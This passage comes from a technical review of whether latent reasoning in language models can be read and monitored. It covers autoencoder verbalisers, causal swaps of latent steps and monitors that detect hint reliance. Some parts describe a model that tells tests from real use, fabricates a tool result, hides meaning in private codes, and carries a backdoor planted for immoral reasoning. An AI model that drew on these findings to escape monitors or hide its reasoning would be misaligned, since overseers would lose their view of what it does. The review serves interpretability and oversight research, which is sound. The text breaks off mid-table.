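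Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, doubt that these checks establish a belief, because a vector that encoded artificial-sounding prompts or benchmark formatting would respond the same way. That seems right, but it leaves a narrower, useful finding that something inside the model distinguishes tests from real use and that this distinction doesn't always appear in the model's output.

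### Does a good round trip mean a true description?

Suppose the verbaliser writes "shellfish" whenever the vector encodes a peanut allergy, and the reconstructor learns to turn "shellfish" back into that vector. The reconstruction is perfect, but an inspector who reads the description will warn the airline about the wrong food. Šekrst and Geld make the general point that reconstruction tests whether a text contains enough information to identify a vector, not whether it describes the vector truly.

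*How robust are natural language autoencoders* tested this on a small model, Qwen2.5-7B. It compared an autoencoder trained in the normal way with one whose warm start used false statements written by Claude. Claude Opus 4.8 then judged how many of the verbalisers' claims were true of the text.

| Warm start | Score after warm start | Final score | True claims after warm start | True claims at the end |
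|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest guesses | 0.61 | 0.70 | 21% | 7.6% |
| False guesses | 0.33 | 0.68 | 0.08% | 0.7% |

The second autoencoder rebuilt vectors almost as well as the first, even though 99.3% of its claims were wrong. Training also made the honest autoencoder's claims less accurate. The second autoencoder probably did well partly because Claude nearly always quoted the last word of the text correctly, even when asked for falsehoods. An autoencoder trained on only the final paragraph of each description, which covers the last word, reached 0.67. Reconstruction may therefore depend mostly on a small true part of the description, and the rest could be almost anything.

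The model was small and the training data limited, and Anthropic's autoencoder for Opus 4.6 makes true claims more often. According to the same post, 64% of its claims about themes are true, compared with 28% of those about named entities and 24% of those about details. But its reconstruction score is lower than the small model's, at 0.61 against 0.70, so a developer can't use reconstruction scores to tell which of two verbalisers makes true claims more often.

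Dingeto examined individual claims from a released autoencoder for the same Qwen model. The test replaced each of 1,517 specific claims, one at a time, with a false alternative and rebuilt the vector. Only about 2% of the changes made the reconstruction noticeably worse. This figure is a lower bound, since a similar check detected a topic known to be in the vector only 28% of the time. Still, if changing "peanut" to "sesame" usually leaves the score unchanged, training does little to favor the right word.

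Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, traces this to the objective, which does not require a description to rule anything out. Denamganaï used the reconstructor to choose between each description and descriptions of vectors from other conversations, and it picked the right one in all 320 comparisons. When the alternative was a fluent description with a single false claim, it picked the right one in 60.2% of 35 comparisons, only one and a half standard errors above chance. However, the test treats the verbaliser's own description as the true one, and some of those descriptions probably already contained errors, which would make the right choice less clear.

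False words that act as a private code, such as "shellfish" for peanuts, would be worse than false details that have no effect, because the reconstruction would depend on them. Dingeto found such codes in all five standard runs of a small artificial setting where the true content was known. A reconstructor trained separately couldn't use them. Such codes seem rare in practice so far. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased descriptions, shuffled them and translated them into French, and lost little accuracy each time. Denamganaï also found that rewording did little harm.

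### Where the invented detail comes from

Chalnev, who independently arrived at much the same method, gives an example in *Cycle consistent activation oracles* where the source text was about Alice giving apples to Bob, but the description was about Sarah giving away marbles. The verbaliser had picked up the pattern of the sentence and guessed the rest.

Guessing can also produce a correct answer that the vector doesn't contain. If the verbaliser can tell that the text is an arithmetic problem, it may work out the result while writing the description. It may also miss a result that the vector does contain. Chalnev gave a model expressions such as "4 * 7 =" and found that the descriptions mostly offered numbers like 5, 10, 12 or 15, whatever the answer. A linear probe on the same vectors got the first digit right every time on problems of medium difficulty. Chalnev's own round trip still picked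 out the right vector from a pool of 1,000 in 95.7% of cases.

Models that hide a secret word can be used to check for text inversion, because the word never appears in the text. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) applied existing verbalisers to twelve such models, and the word appeared in the descriptions at 14% to 27% of positions. The verbalisers can't have copied it from the text, though they might sometimes have guessed it from the model's hints. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) report that verbalisers mostly keep working on lightly fine-tuned models. When the researchers combined vectors as in a word analogy, the descriptions usually included the word that completed the analogy.

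### Limits and attempts to fix them

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge most of these problems. They recommend reading descriptions for themes and giving more weight to claims that recur at several positions. Deleting true claims hurt reconstruction more than deleting false ones, but the difference was too noisy to show whether an individual claim was true. They add that some information may not be expressible in words, and that a verbaliser reads only one layer. In the Haiku audit, descriptions from autoencoders trained at a later layer never mentioned the reward model.

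Each description also covers only one position. The allergy may be stored in the keys and values at the word "peanut", where a later layer can fetch it when the airline's form appears. A description of the latest vector could then correctly omit the allergy, and an inspector could easily conclude that the assistant had forgotten it. Describing every position takes about 500 tokens per position, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical beyond about 10,000 positions.

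In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) addressed several of these limits on Qwen3-8B. Their verbaliser received vectors from 28 layers, along with a summary of earlier positions. For the last 50 training steps, they also rewarded true claims and penalised false ones, which made the checkable claims substantially more accurate. When they applied that reward throughout training, the descriptions became vague.

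Other tests are closer to an auditor's work. In one, a tool the model needs is broken, and the model makes up a result without saying so, as if the booking assistant had written "airline notified" when the airline's form never loaded. Some descriptions of vectors from the invented passage contained phrases like "mock license records", which suggest that the model's state encoded the content as fake. In another test, Qwen judged a writer's native language or a book's period more accurately from descriptions than from the text. But Claude Opus 4.8 did much better with the text alone, so for these questions an auditor would be better off having a stronger model read the text.

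Every test score rose sharply in the first 100 training steps. After that, some scores fell, including those for a book's period and for the methods behind a maths answer, while reconstruction kept improving. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that details that help rebuild the vector displace details useful to an auditor. So even where reconstruction and description improve together at first, they may not keep doing so.

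### Putting the rebuilt vector back

All these tools run alongside the assistant's computation, which continues with the original vector. If a tool scores 0.7, the rebuilt vector is missing 30% of the variance, but the assistant loses none of it.

One could turn the description into a bottleneck by making the assistant continue from the rebuilt vector. The drop in performance would then measure how much the assistant needed what the description left out. Researchers already do this with *sparse autoencoders*, networks that rebuild a vector from a few learned directions. *SharedSAE* (2026) measures how well the model predicts text (its cross-entropy, CE, where lower is better) with the original vectors, the rebuilt ones and the average vector, and reports

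$$\text{share recovered} = \frac{\text{CE}_{\text{average}} - \text{CE}_{\text{rebuilt}}}{\text{CE}_{\text{average}} - \text{CE}_{\text{original}}}$$

If the loss is 5.0 with the average vector, 2.6 with the rebuilt vector and 2.0 with the original, the share is $(5.0 - 2.6) / (5.0 - 2.0) = 0.8$. *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) runs the same test with a vector of zeros in place of the average. The result can differ considerably from the reconstruction score, because the missing 30% of the variance might be irrelevant to later layers or essential to them.

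Nobody appears to have published this measurement for a natural language autoencoder. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues came closest in their rabbit experiment, where they replaced the model's vector at the line break with one rebuilt from the edited description. This changed nothing on Opus 4.6. Haiku 3.5, with an autoencoder trained at the layer where earlier work had located the planning, consistently wrote "mouse". But they replaced only that one vector, to see whether an edit would take effect, and didn't measure what the unedited description had lost.

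A full test would have to replace the vectors at every position in the layer, because otherwise later layers could get the allergy from a position that still had its original vector. It would also need a separate score for rare but important steps such as the airline's form. The "shellfish" code would still pass, because the reconstructor would turn it back into peanuts. This is why, under Redwood Research's rule, text that training has shaped to suit the reconstructor doesn't count as readable. Having another model paraphrase each description before the reconstructor reads it would catch codes that depend on particular wording, but not the "shellfish" code, because a paraphrase would keep the false meaning. To catch that code, the tester would need a reconstructor trained separately on descriptions known to be true.

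Translating latent states into text is practical for an experiment, but not for everyday use. At 500 tokens per description, replacing every vector in one layer for a 1,000-token booking conversation would take 500,000 tokens.

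## Does a readable latent state show what the model used?

An inspector who reads "passenger has a peanut allergy" in one of the booking assistant's latent steps doesn't know whether the assistant used that step to fill in the airline's form. The assistant may have used the traveller's message instead, since it is still in its context.

A *causal intervention* can help show whether the model used what we read from the vector, which closer reading can't settle. Researchers delete the vector, add noise to it or replace it with one from another booking, then check whether the form changes as expected from the reading. Several groups have done this, mostly with Coconut and CODI, and they disagree about how strongly a decodable step indicates what the model used.

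### Sensible steps in the vectors

Latent steps often decode into a sensible solution. Dilgren and Wiegreffe (2026), in *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?*, trained GPT-2 and Llama 3.2 1B with both methods, using six latent steps. One of their school maths problems is to find how long Carmen spent on 3 crosswords at 10 minutes each and 8 sudokus at 5 minutes each. The written solution is 10 × 3 = 30, 5 × 8 = 40, 30 + 40 = 70. When they applied the logit lens to Coconut's latent steps, the top-scoring numbers were 30, then 40, then 70.

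To check this on many problems, they wrote a program that works backwards from the answer. For each intermediate result, it checks whether the result is among the ten highest-scoring tokens at some latent step, and whether the numbers that produced it appear at earlier positions. It ignores plus and minus signs, which the latent steps rarely encode.

For problems that Coconut on GPT-2 answered correctly, the program found the standard solution in 54% of cases. This rose to 65% when other valid solutions counted, and to 93% when the input numbers could also come from the question. The other three models reached 65% to 71% with the question's numbers and only 8% to 17% without them, so their vectors seem to hold results but not inputs. As a control, the program looked for solutions to unrelated problems, and it found even the best of five in 2% to 8% of cases. The right solution also appeared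 in 24% to 36% of wrongly answered problems, but a wrong one was more prominent.

Dilgren and Wiegreffe also tried to read latent steps without knowing the solution in advance. Their second program guesses a calculation for each step and then changes one of the numbers in the question. If the step holds 10 × 3 = 30, changing the number of crosswords Carmen solves from 3 to 4 should change the step's result to 40. The program makes three such changes per step. On 460 problems, it verified a complete chain for 93% of the correct answers from Coconut on GPT-2 when one success in three was enough, and for 67% when all three had to succeed. The verification rate was up to 62 percentage points lower for wrong answers, so a missing chain could warn a user not to trust the result. The rate was also up to 49 points lower with Coconut on Llama than on GPT-2.

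This test changes the question but doesn't directly change the latent step, so a step that tracks the calculation without affecting the answer would also pass. Dilgren and Wiegreffe acknowledge this and don't claim that the models use the chains they found. They also point out that both methods learn from written solutions, and that a model with less training on language might be much harder to read.

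Chang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking the Black Box of Latent Reasoning*, make the stronger claim that latent vectors faithfully encode reasoning steps and that early ones act as "causal hubs". In their models, which had 3 to 8 billion parameters, a simple linear map could turn latent vectors into close matches for the hidden states of a model that writes out the same solution. The logit lens's top-ranked token matched the written step 38% of the time.

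They also trained a function to fall in value from each latent step to the next. It fell at every step in 99% of chains, which they interpret as a steady descent towards the solution. But a function that only recognised each vector's position in the sequence would fall just as consistently.

Chang and colleagues' causal results are weaker than their claim. Removing every latent step changed only 10.7% of answers, and replacing the whole latent sequence with another problem's changed 2.5%. Replacing written reasoning in the same way changed 95.0%. They still call the latent replacement an effective transfer of a plan, because the model moved towards the other problem's answer in 48.3% of cases. A small disturbance that pushed the model randomly towards or away from that answer would produce about the same figure.

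Deliberate edits had more effect. When Chang and colleagues nudged an early vector in the direction that made the correct answer more likely, 24.1% of answers changed. So the network responds to these vectors, but an edit chosen to favour one answer doesn't test what the vector meant before the edit. They also report that various edits improved accuracy by 0.4 to 1.8 points on every model and benchmark they tried. These gains may be useful to developers, but a model can improve for reasons unrelated to the proposed reading of its vectors.

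### Removing the latent steps

Dilgren and Wiegreffe first tested whether the models needed their latent steps at all. They ended latent reasoning early and recorded how many steps each model needed before it settled on its final answer. Every model needed some latent steps on maths problems. On two logic datasets, the latent models rarely needed any, while models that wrote out their reasoning needed 47% to 98% of it.

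One of those datasets, ProsQA, was the main showcase for Coconut. Each question lists links such as "Every dax is a wug" and asks which of two categories something belongs to. On GPT-2, Coconut answered 98.0% of questions correctly, compared with 74.2% for a model that wrote out its reasoning and 76.0% for one that answered immediately.

But Coconut's training had also included worked solutions, while the immediate-answer model's had not. Dilgren and Wiegreffe therefore trained models that could answer in all three ways, so that the training was the same for each. Coconut then did equally well on ProsQA with and without latent steps, and CODI's two scores were within 0.4 points of each other. This suggests that Coconut's original lead over immediate answers probably came from its training and not from extra computation in the latent steps.

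Even on maths, the latent steps showed little benefit in this comparison. Coconut's scores with and without them were within a point of each other. CODI's latent steps raised its score by 5.9 points on GPT-2 but lowered it by 2.4 on Llama.

The results differ for models trained to answer only after latent reasoning. In *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations*, Aswal, Ferraz and colleagues (2026) removed the latent steps from four such GPT-2 models: Coconut, CODI and two controls. The "pause" control follows Coconut's training schedule but fills the latent positions with fixed learned tokens, so it never feeds a result back as the next input. The "mixed" control is Coconut with 30% of its training examples drawn from other stages of the schedule. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

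| Model | Logic, with latent steps | Logic, without | Maths, with latent steps | Maths, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coconut | 98.0 | 97.8 | 35.7 | 7.7 |
| Mixed | 96.0 | 91.8 | 30.8 | 39.1 |
| CODI | 80.0 | 80.0 | 41.8 | 25.6 |
| Pause | 95.4 | 95.6 | 26.4 | 21.4 |

Without its latent steps, Coconut loses almost nothing on logic but most of its accuracy on maths. Part of the loss on maths may come from a lack of training in answering immediately, because Dilgren and Wiegreffe's GPT-2, which was trained to do that, got 16.8%, more than twice Coconut's score without latent steps. The mixed model improved when its latent steps were removed, perhaps because it had been trained to write out full solutions and went back to doing so. A fall in accuracy after removal therefore shows that a particular model relies on its latent steps, but not that the problem requires them.

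### The same patterns in other models

Hao and colleagues interpreted Coconut's vectors on ProsQA as a search along several paths at once. After one latent step, the model spreads its probability over several reachable categories, and with further steps it concentrates that probability on the ones that lead to the answer. Aswal and colleagues found this pattern in both Coconut and the pause model, which lacks the feedback that was supposed to drive the search. In the mixed model, which has the feedback, the probability on the right categories instead started high and fell. The pattern seems to depend on the training schedule more than on the feedback.

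The result on maths was similar. The pause model's latent positions decoded into intermediate results more often overall than CODI's vectors did, although the pause model solved far fewer problems. Earlier researchers had described CODI's vectors as a scratchpad because many of them decode into such results. A GPT-2 trained only on written reasoning showed some of the same step-by-step pattern. In every model, the match between a latent step and the corresponding written step declined sharply later in the solution.

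Aswal and colleagues also state in their introduction that such patterns appear in untrained models, which would suggest that the patterns came from the decoder rather than the vectors. Their experiments don't support this claim, since the original GPT-2, with no training on these tasks, stayed near zero on both. The intermediate numbers are therefore probably in the vectors, as Dilgren and Wiegreffe's test with unrelated solutions also suggests, but ordinary training on worked solutions can put them there without latent reasoning.

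To find out which vectors affect the answer, Aswal and colleagues ran each model on a question and then on a partner question with a different answer. They repeated the partner run with vectors copied in from the first run, and measured how far this restored the original output:

$$\text{recovery} = 1 - \frac{\text{KL}_{\text{copied}}}{\text{KL}_{\text{partner}}}$$

Here KL is the distance between a run's output probabilities and those of the first run. A recovery of 1 means the copied vectors fully restored the original output, and 0 means they had no effect.

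On logic problems, vectors copied from the question's words restored the output, but vectors from the latent steps had no effect. On maths problems, copying all the latent steps together gave the best recovery in Coconut, CODI and the mixed model, even though the rest of the context still contained the partner question. The maths result is probably the best evidence so far that latent steps can carry the information an answer depends on.

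The latent steps on logic questions weren't completely disconnected from the answers either. Aswal and colleagues found the directions in each vector to which the model's error was most sensitive. Deleting those directions left accuracy on logic unchanged, but greatly amplifying them changed more answers in Coconut and the pause model than amplifying random directions did. They conclude that influence is a matter of degree, which seems right. But they amplified the directions by up to 100 times, and an effect from such an abnormal vector shows that a connection exists but is little evidence of whether the model uses it in ordinary operation.

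### Swapping states between paired questions

A model that reasons along a chain of links should change its answer when someone changes a link. In *Final Checkpoints Are Not Enough*, the researchers edited one sentence in each of 405 ProsQA questions so that the other option became correct, and used a search program to confirm it. They then measured *counterfactual responsiveness*, the share of originally correct answers that changed to the new correct one:

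$$\text{CFR} = \Pr\left(\hat{y}(x') = B \mid \hat{y}(x) = A\right)$$

Here $x$ is the original question with correct answer $A$, $x'$ is the edited question with correct answer $B$, and $\hat{y}$ is the model's answer.

With GPT-2, a model that wrote out its reasoning scored 72.5%, Coconut 16.6%, CODI 3.8%, and a model that answered immediately 0.3%. Coconut was the most accurate of the four on the original questions, but it kept its old answer on 326 of the 405 edited ones.

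On 345 matched questions, Coconut answered 96.81% correctly after an edit that left the correct answer unchanged, and 20.87% after an edit that changed it. General confusion is therefore unlikely to explain the lower accuracy, although a model that ignored every edit would show much the same contrast.

Earlier in its training, Coconut had followed most edits. As a vector replaced the third written step, accuracy rose from 72.8% to 90.6% and responsiveness to edits fell from 69.5% to 28.3%. When the researchers delayed the replacement by six epochs (passes through the training data), the drop in responsiveness also came six epochs later.

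The most direct test was to swap latent states between the two versions of a question. If the states held the path that determined the answer, giving the original question the edited question's states should have produced the edited answer. The researchers tried 405 pairs in both directions at three points in training, and only two of the 2,430 answers changed. The count was the same whether they swapped the first two latent steps or all of them. Putting a question's own states back reproduced its output exactly, so the software was working.

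At the earliest of the three points, the model had only two latent steps, wrote out the rest of its reasoning and still followed most edits. Even then, the swap changed at most two answers, so the model must have got the changed link mainly from the question, not the latent steps.

The same researchers got very different results on maths. They trained one Coconut model to write a number and another to choose between two options for the same problems. Early in training and again at the end, they replaced all the latent states with those from another question. The share of answers this changed rose from 88.67% to 93.23% for the model that wrote numbers, and fell from 33.33% to 11.33% for the model that chose between two options.

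Some of this gap comes from the answer format. A model forced to guess would keep its answer about half the time with two options, but hardly ever when it can write any number. Still, 11.33% is well below half. With two options, a model might rule one out by its size or some other clue, without finishing the calculation. The researchers don't attribute the gap to the format alone, because they trained the models separately and had to add wrong options to one dataset.

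The size of an effect also depends on what replaces the vector. With CODI on Llama, substituting average vectors changed 0.39% of ProsQA answers, random noise 1.40%, and zeros 36.91%. Zeros are unlike anything the network normally receives, so they may disrupt the computation even if the original vector held nothing the model needed. States from a real question are a fairer replacement.

### A bypass through the question

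In all of these experiments, the model normally keeps the question in its context while it answers, which helps explain most of the results. If the model can get the answer from the question in one pass, its latent steps may hold a correct solution that has no effect on the answer. ReLAT is the extreme case, since its adapted model answers from the question without receiving the latent vectors.

This would explain why the results differ by task. On ProsQA, a small model can apparently choose between the two categories without following the chain, so removing or swapping latent states has little effect on its answers. Open-ended maths problems have no options to choose from and need several calculations that build on each other. GPT-2 can't solve most of these problems in a single pass, so when trained to answer after latent steps, it depends on those steps.

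Model size might also explain why Chang and colleagues saw such small effects. A larger model can do more in one pass, so it may rely less on its latent steps. This is only a guess, since they don't say which model produced those figures. If it is right, experiments on GPT-2 could overstate how much larger models depend on their latent reasoning.

The bypass also limits what a failed intervention can prove. Aswal and colleagues note that networks often have several ways to reach the same answer. A model may use its latent steps when they are present and rely on the question alone when they are missing, so removing the steps could change nothing even though the model had been using them. Swapping is a stricter test because the model receives a state that contradicts the question. Swapping changed only two of 2,430 answers, which shows that the states almost never decided the answer when the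 question was available. This result doesn't prove that the states were empty, because a model that uses both could still give the answer that fits the question.

Training can make a model follow the reasoning path more closely. *Final Checkpoints Are Not Enough* trained each Coconut vector to predict the category that the replaced step had reached. Final responsiveness rose from about 10% to 30%, and accuracy rose from 90% to 96%. The researchers caution that a model can follow edits without using its latent states to do so. They would have to repeat the swap on the improved model to find out whether it uses them.

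### Detection without explanation

An inspector may not need to know how the model reached its answer. To detect a property, a monitor only has to give higher scores when the property is present. For example, it might raise an alarm when the booking assistant's vectors show a pattern associated with favouring one airline, without identifying the calculation that led to the booking.

Ferreira, Aziz and Titov (2026), in *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?*, tested whether latent reasoning makes this kind of detection harder. They added a hint such as "I think the answer is 1020" to each question and counted the model as relying on the hint if

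$$\hat{y}_{\text{hint}} \neq \hat{y}_{\text{no hint}} \quad \text{and} \quad \hat{y}_{\text{hint}} = \text{the hinted answer}$$

The monitor saw only the run with the hint. The hint was always correct, because a wrong hint would have made reliance easy to detect. Models rarely give a particular wrong answer by themselves, so the monitor could have just checked whether the model's answer matched the hint.

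Ferreira and colleagues used Llama 3.2 1B in four forms: one that answers immediately, one that writes out its reasoning, CODI, and SIM-CoT built on CODI. Some of these hardly used hints at first, so the researchers trained all four to use them. One kind of monitor was a language model trained to spot hint use from text, which for the latent models included a logit-lens readout of the latent steps. The other kind was a probe on the model's internal vectors at the answer.

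The scores below are AUROC, the chance that a monitor ranks a random case of hint use above a random case without it. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing. Monitors trained on GSM8k (maths) and ECQA (common-sense questions) were also tested on SVAMP and SIQA, two datasets that were not in their training data. The GSM8k and ECQA figures come from subtracting the changes that Ferreira and colleagues report, so they may be off by 0.01 because of rounding.

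| Model | What the monitor reads | GSM8k | SVAMP | ECQA | SIQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate answer | Answer | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.71 | 0.67 |
| Immediate answer | Internal vectors | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.94 | 0.88 |
| Written reasoning | Reasoning and answer | 0.92 | 0.89 | 0.68 | 0.64 |
| Written reasoning | Internal vectors | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.81 | 0.76 |
| CODI | Logit-lens text | 0.89 | 0.83 | 0.77 | 0.63 |
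| CODI | Internal vectors | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.91 | 0.74 |
| SIM-CoT | Logit-lens text | 0.89 | 0.79 | 0.77 | 0.57 |
| SIM-CoT | Internal vectors | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.78 | 0.53 |

On maths, a monitor with access to the vectors did about as well with latent reasoning as with written reasoning. On common-sense questions, it did better with CODI than with written reasoning on the familiar dataset, but that advantage disappeared on the new one. Ferreira and colleagues conclude that the task and the monitor's level of access matter more than whether the reasoning is latent.

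Written reasoning helped the monitor on maths because the model often contradicted itself. When the model relied on the hint, its answer disagreed with its last calculation in 79% of cases, compared with 4% otherwise. On common-sense questions, the model could usually find some support for the hinted option, so the mismatch rates were only 26% and 7%. When Ferreira and colleagues replaced the reasoning in the hint-reliant cases with reasoning from other, randomly chosen questions, the monitor's score rose from 0.68 to 0.82. The monitor had learned to detect mismatches, which doesn't require information about how the hint affected the answer.

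Training each step of SIM-CoT to be readable didn't make the model easier to monitor. On common-sense questions, its own decoder produced only fragments that began with "People". On maths, the decoder's output was repetitive and worked less well than the logit lens.

The model that answers immediately has no intermediate reasoning, yet the probe did at least as well on it as on any other model, so high scores aren't evidence that the monitor is reading the reasoning. The monitor may instead score well by detecting which questions are too hard for the model, because the hint is always correct and a model counts as relying on it only if it would otherwise have got the question wrong. Using wrong hints, or comparing questions of equal difficulty, would help to test this.

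Ramjee tried to detect something closer to a hidden intention. In his GPT-2, the first of two triggers was meant to start immoral reasoning, and he looked for that reasoning with linear probes. He trained the probes to distinguish runs with both triggers, where the model mostly acted immorally, from runs with only the second. He then tested them on runs with only the first trigger and runs with neither, two conditions in which the model's actions were almost equally moral. Probe accuracy was 89.4% at the first latent step and 58.3% at the sixth, compared with 50% for guessing.

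Ramjee interprets this as the model planning something immoral and then suppressing it. His choice of pairs prevents the probes from relying on the second trigger, but the two members of each pair still differ in the first. A probe could just be detecting that the first trigger was in the input, and that trace might fade over later steps. The model's behaviour doesn't require immoral reasoning either, since the model only has to retain the first trigger and act on it if the second is also present.

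One way to check would be to train in a third trigger that appears as often as the other two but has no effect on the reasoning. If the probe also reacted to that trigger, it would be detecting triggers rather than immoral plans. The probe might still work well as an alarm for this backdoor.

### Making the latent state the only route

The clearest test would be to train a model to read the question and produce its latent steps, and then block the answer from attending to the question. If developers deleted the question's keys and values as well as its text, information about the question could reach the answer only through the latent steps.

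That would show that the answer depends on the latent steps, but a decoder could still misread them. To test a reading, researchers should predict a specific new answer before they intervene. In Carmen's problem, the step that decodes as 30 is supposed to hold the time spent on crosswords. A paired problem with 6 crosswords would have 60 there. If researchers copy the paired problem's step into the original and let the model recompute the later steps, the answer should change from 70 to 100. If it changes to 83, the step matters but the reading is wrong or incomplete. If it stays at 70, the model may get the number another way, or the answer may not depend on that step.

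Researchers would need to swap an early latent step, because the last one may already hold the final answer, and moving that would show only that the model can copy it. They should also try random changes of the same size, run the same test on a model without feedback, such as the pause model, and count how often the answer becomes exactly 100. A count of all changes, like the 93.23% on open maths problems, also includes answers that changed because the replacement disrupted the model's computation.

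Success with a model blocked from rereading the question wouldn't show that an ordinary assistant, which can reread it, uses its latent steps in the same way. For a model already in use, the closest test would apply the same paired swaps to tasks that the model can't solve without latent steps, even after practice. For the booking assistant, that could mean taking two requests that differ only in the allergy and swapping the states just before the assistant fills in the airline's form. If the form still lists the allergy from the message in the context, a readable "peanut" in the vector doesn't show what the assistant will write.

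## What readable state costs and whether training erodes it

Developers who have the booking assistant reason in vectors usually want faster, cheaper or better answers. If readable reasoning is nearly as fast and accurate, a company can keep it as a bottleneck. If it is much slower or less accurate, competitors who drop it will gain an advantage, and inspectors will have to rely on hybrids or translators. A company that keeps the text also has to check whether training has changed what the words mean.

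### The case for computing in vectors

Ouali and colleagues list three drawbacks of written reasoning. Longer reasoning takes more compute, much of the text adds little, and a model that has written "take the morning flight" has to write more to explore the evening one.

A vector could help because it can hold far more information than a written token. A token carries about 17 bits at most, and Kuratov and colleagues got nearly 300 times as much usable information into one vector. Trained latent reasoners store far less per vector. In Ouali and colleagues' FLaRe system, eight vectors replace written solutions with a median length of 21 tokens, which is fewer than three tokens per vector. Those solutions were bare calculations, such as 600 × 30 / 100 = 180. When the solutions were full sentences, eight vectors preserved fewer than half of them exactly.

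Supporters also argue that vectors can keep several candidate paths open. Hao and colleagues proposed this for Coconut in 2024, but Ouali and colleagues cite later work in which the overlapping paths collapse into one after fine-tuning. FLaRe gets its alternatives from randomness. It starts with eight vectors of random noise and refines them together over $S$ steps:

$$z_{s+1} = z_s + \frac{1}{S}\, v_\theta(z_s, t_s, q)$$

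Here $q$ is the question, $t_s$ is how far the refinement has gone, and $v_\theta$ is the model's learned direction from noise to a compressed solution. This technique is called *flow matching*. Different noise can lead to different reasoning, and a longer solution needs no extra refinement steps.

Ouali and colleagues sampled 16 sets of vectors for each school maths problem. When a separate decoder wrote each set out as a solution, at least one was correct for 77.3% of problems, compared with 62.6% for a single set. When the model answered directly from the vectors, as it does in normal use, the figures were 66.2% and 59.1%, and a majority vote did slightly worse than a single attempt. So the vectors contain different solution paths, but the model makes limited use of them when it answers directly.

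### Accuracy and time on the same models

The scores below are percentages of school maths problems solved. The KaVa method trains latent reasoning to match a compressed cache from written reasoning.

| Method | Qwen2.5 0.5B | Llama 3.2 1B | Llama 3.2 3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written reasoning | 59.7 | 62.5 | 72.4 |
| Immediate answer | 27.3 | 35.0 | 39.2 |
| Coconut | 28.2 | 36.1 | 45.3 |
| CODI | 39.1 | 55.6 | 59.5 |
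| KaVa | 46.9 | 56.5 | 65.7 |
| FLaRe | 53.8 | 59.1 | 65.2 |

Latent designs have improved a lot since Coconut, which barely beats answering immediately on the two smaller models. But written reasoning still leads the best latent designs by 3 to 7 points, and the lead doesn't shrink steadily as models grow. Differences of a point or two between latent methods mean little, because Ouali and colleagues found that reproductions of the same baseline can differ by up to nine points.

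The advantage of latent reasoning is speed. Ouali and colleagues timed several 1-billion-parameter models on one graphics card, one question at a time.

| Method | Correct (%) | Passes before the answer | Milliseconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate answer | 30.3 | 0 | 40 |
| Written reasoning | 59.3 | 24 | 267 |
| Coconut | 36.0 | 6 | 104 |
| CODI | 55.6 | 6 | 136 |
| FLaRe, 2 steps | 57.4 | 4 | 68 |
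| FLaRe, 20 steps | 59.1 | 40 | 461 |
| FLaRe, 20 steps, decoded into text | 62.6 | 66 | 959 |

With two steps, FLaRe reaches 97% of the accuracy of written reasoning in a quarter of the time. That comparison uses a weaker written model than the one in the accuracy table, which solved 62.5%. FLaRe reaches 92% of the stronger model's accuracy. The time saved is only a fifth of a second because the written solutions are short. Taobao's recommender, which replaced far longer reasoning, saved much more. ReLAT's repeated updates nearly tripled the time per answer.

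Decoding the vectors so that they can be read adds about half a second, as the last row shows. A developer who inspected each solution before the model answered would therefore wait more than three times as long as for written reasoning. Decoding a sample afterwards would take less time, but it couldn't stop a bad booking.

### Mixing latent steps into text

A model can also write most of its reasoning and use vectors only in places. Liu, Min and Cheng (2026), in *Latent Thoughts Tuning*, trained models to insert latent steps where they are unsure of the next word. Each inserted vector blends a hidden state $h$ with $e_{\text{pred}}$, a weighted mixture of the embeddings of likely next words:

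$$z = \alpha h + (1-\alpha)\, e_{\text{pred}}$$

They compared this hybrid with written reasoning and Coconut on three Llama models. The scores are average accuracies over four maths benchmarks.

| Method | 1B | 3B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written reasoning | 29.9 | 50.5 | 61.7 |
| Coconut | 25.2 | 50.3 | 41.5 |
| Hybrid | 36.4 | 52.4 | 68.8 |

Coconut did worse at 8 billion parameters than at 3 billion. Liu and colleagues attribute this to a mismatch between the hidden states Coconut feeds back and the model's input embeddings. The 8B model uses separate embeddings for input and output, which makes the mismatch worse, and Coconut's vectors for different questions became almost identical. The hybrid had the same problem when Liu and colleagues left out the word mixture, and its score fell to 45.3. A badly built latent step can be worse than none, since the hybrid scored 61.6 with meaningless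 pause tokens in place of the vectors.

The hybrid's lead over written reasoning is harder to judge because the written baseline was weak. The 3B model that wrote out its reasoning solved 29.5% of the school maths problems in this study. The figure was 72.4% in the comparison by Ouali and colleagues, who used a training set about 50 times as large. Latent steps may help most when a model hasn't yet learned to reason well in words.

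### LaTER: exploring in vectors, then writing

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LaTER*, tested a hybrid on larger models and harder problems. They argue that vectors suit early exploration, while text suits exact calculation and checking. LaTER therefore begins in latent form and then writes an ordinary chain of thought:

1. The model reads the question and produces a final hidden vector $h_s$.
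2. A fixed matrix converts $h_s$ into an input vector, and the model runs again without choosing a word.
3. At each latent step, a program computes which words the model would have chosen. It uses these probabilities $p_s$ only to decide when to stop.
4. The program switches to text when the probabilities become very spread out, or when the top-ranked token is one that normally ends the model's reasoning or reply.
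5. The model writes its reasoning and answer, with the keys and values from the latent steps still in its cache.

The program measures the spread by entropy:

$$\mathcal{H}_s = -\sum_i p_s(i) \log p_s(i)$$

and switches once $\mathcal{H}_s$ exceeds 7. With natural logarithms, this is the entropy of an even choice among about 1,100 tokens.

This version needs no training. Li and colleagues also trained a version on 69,745 examples to teach it when to stop. Each example allowed about one latent step for every two tokens in a short description of the solution plan, or 41 steps on average. As a control, they trained the same model on the same shortened solutions without latent steps. The table gives accuracy for Qwen3-14B, with the average number of tokens, including latent steps, in brackets.

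| Version | AIME 2025 | MATH-500 | GPQA | MBPP+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
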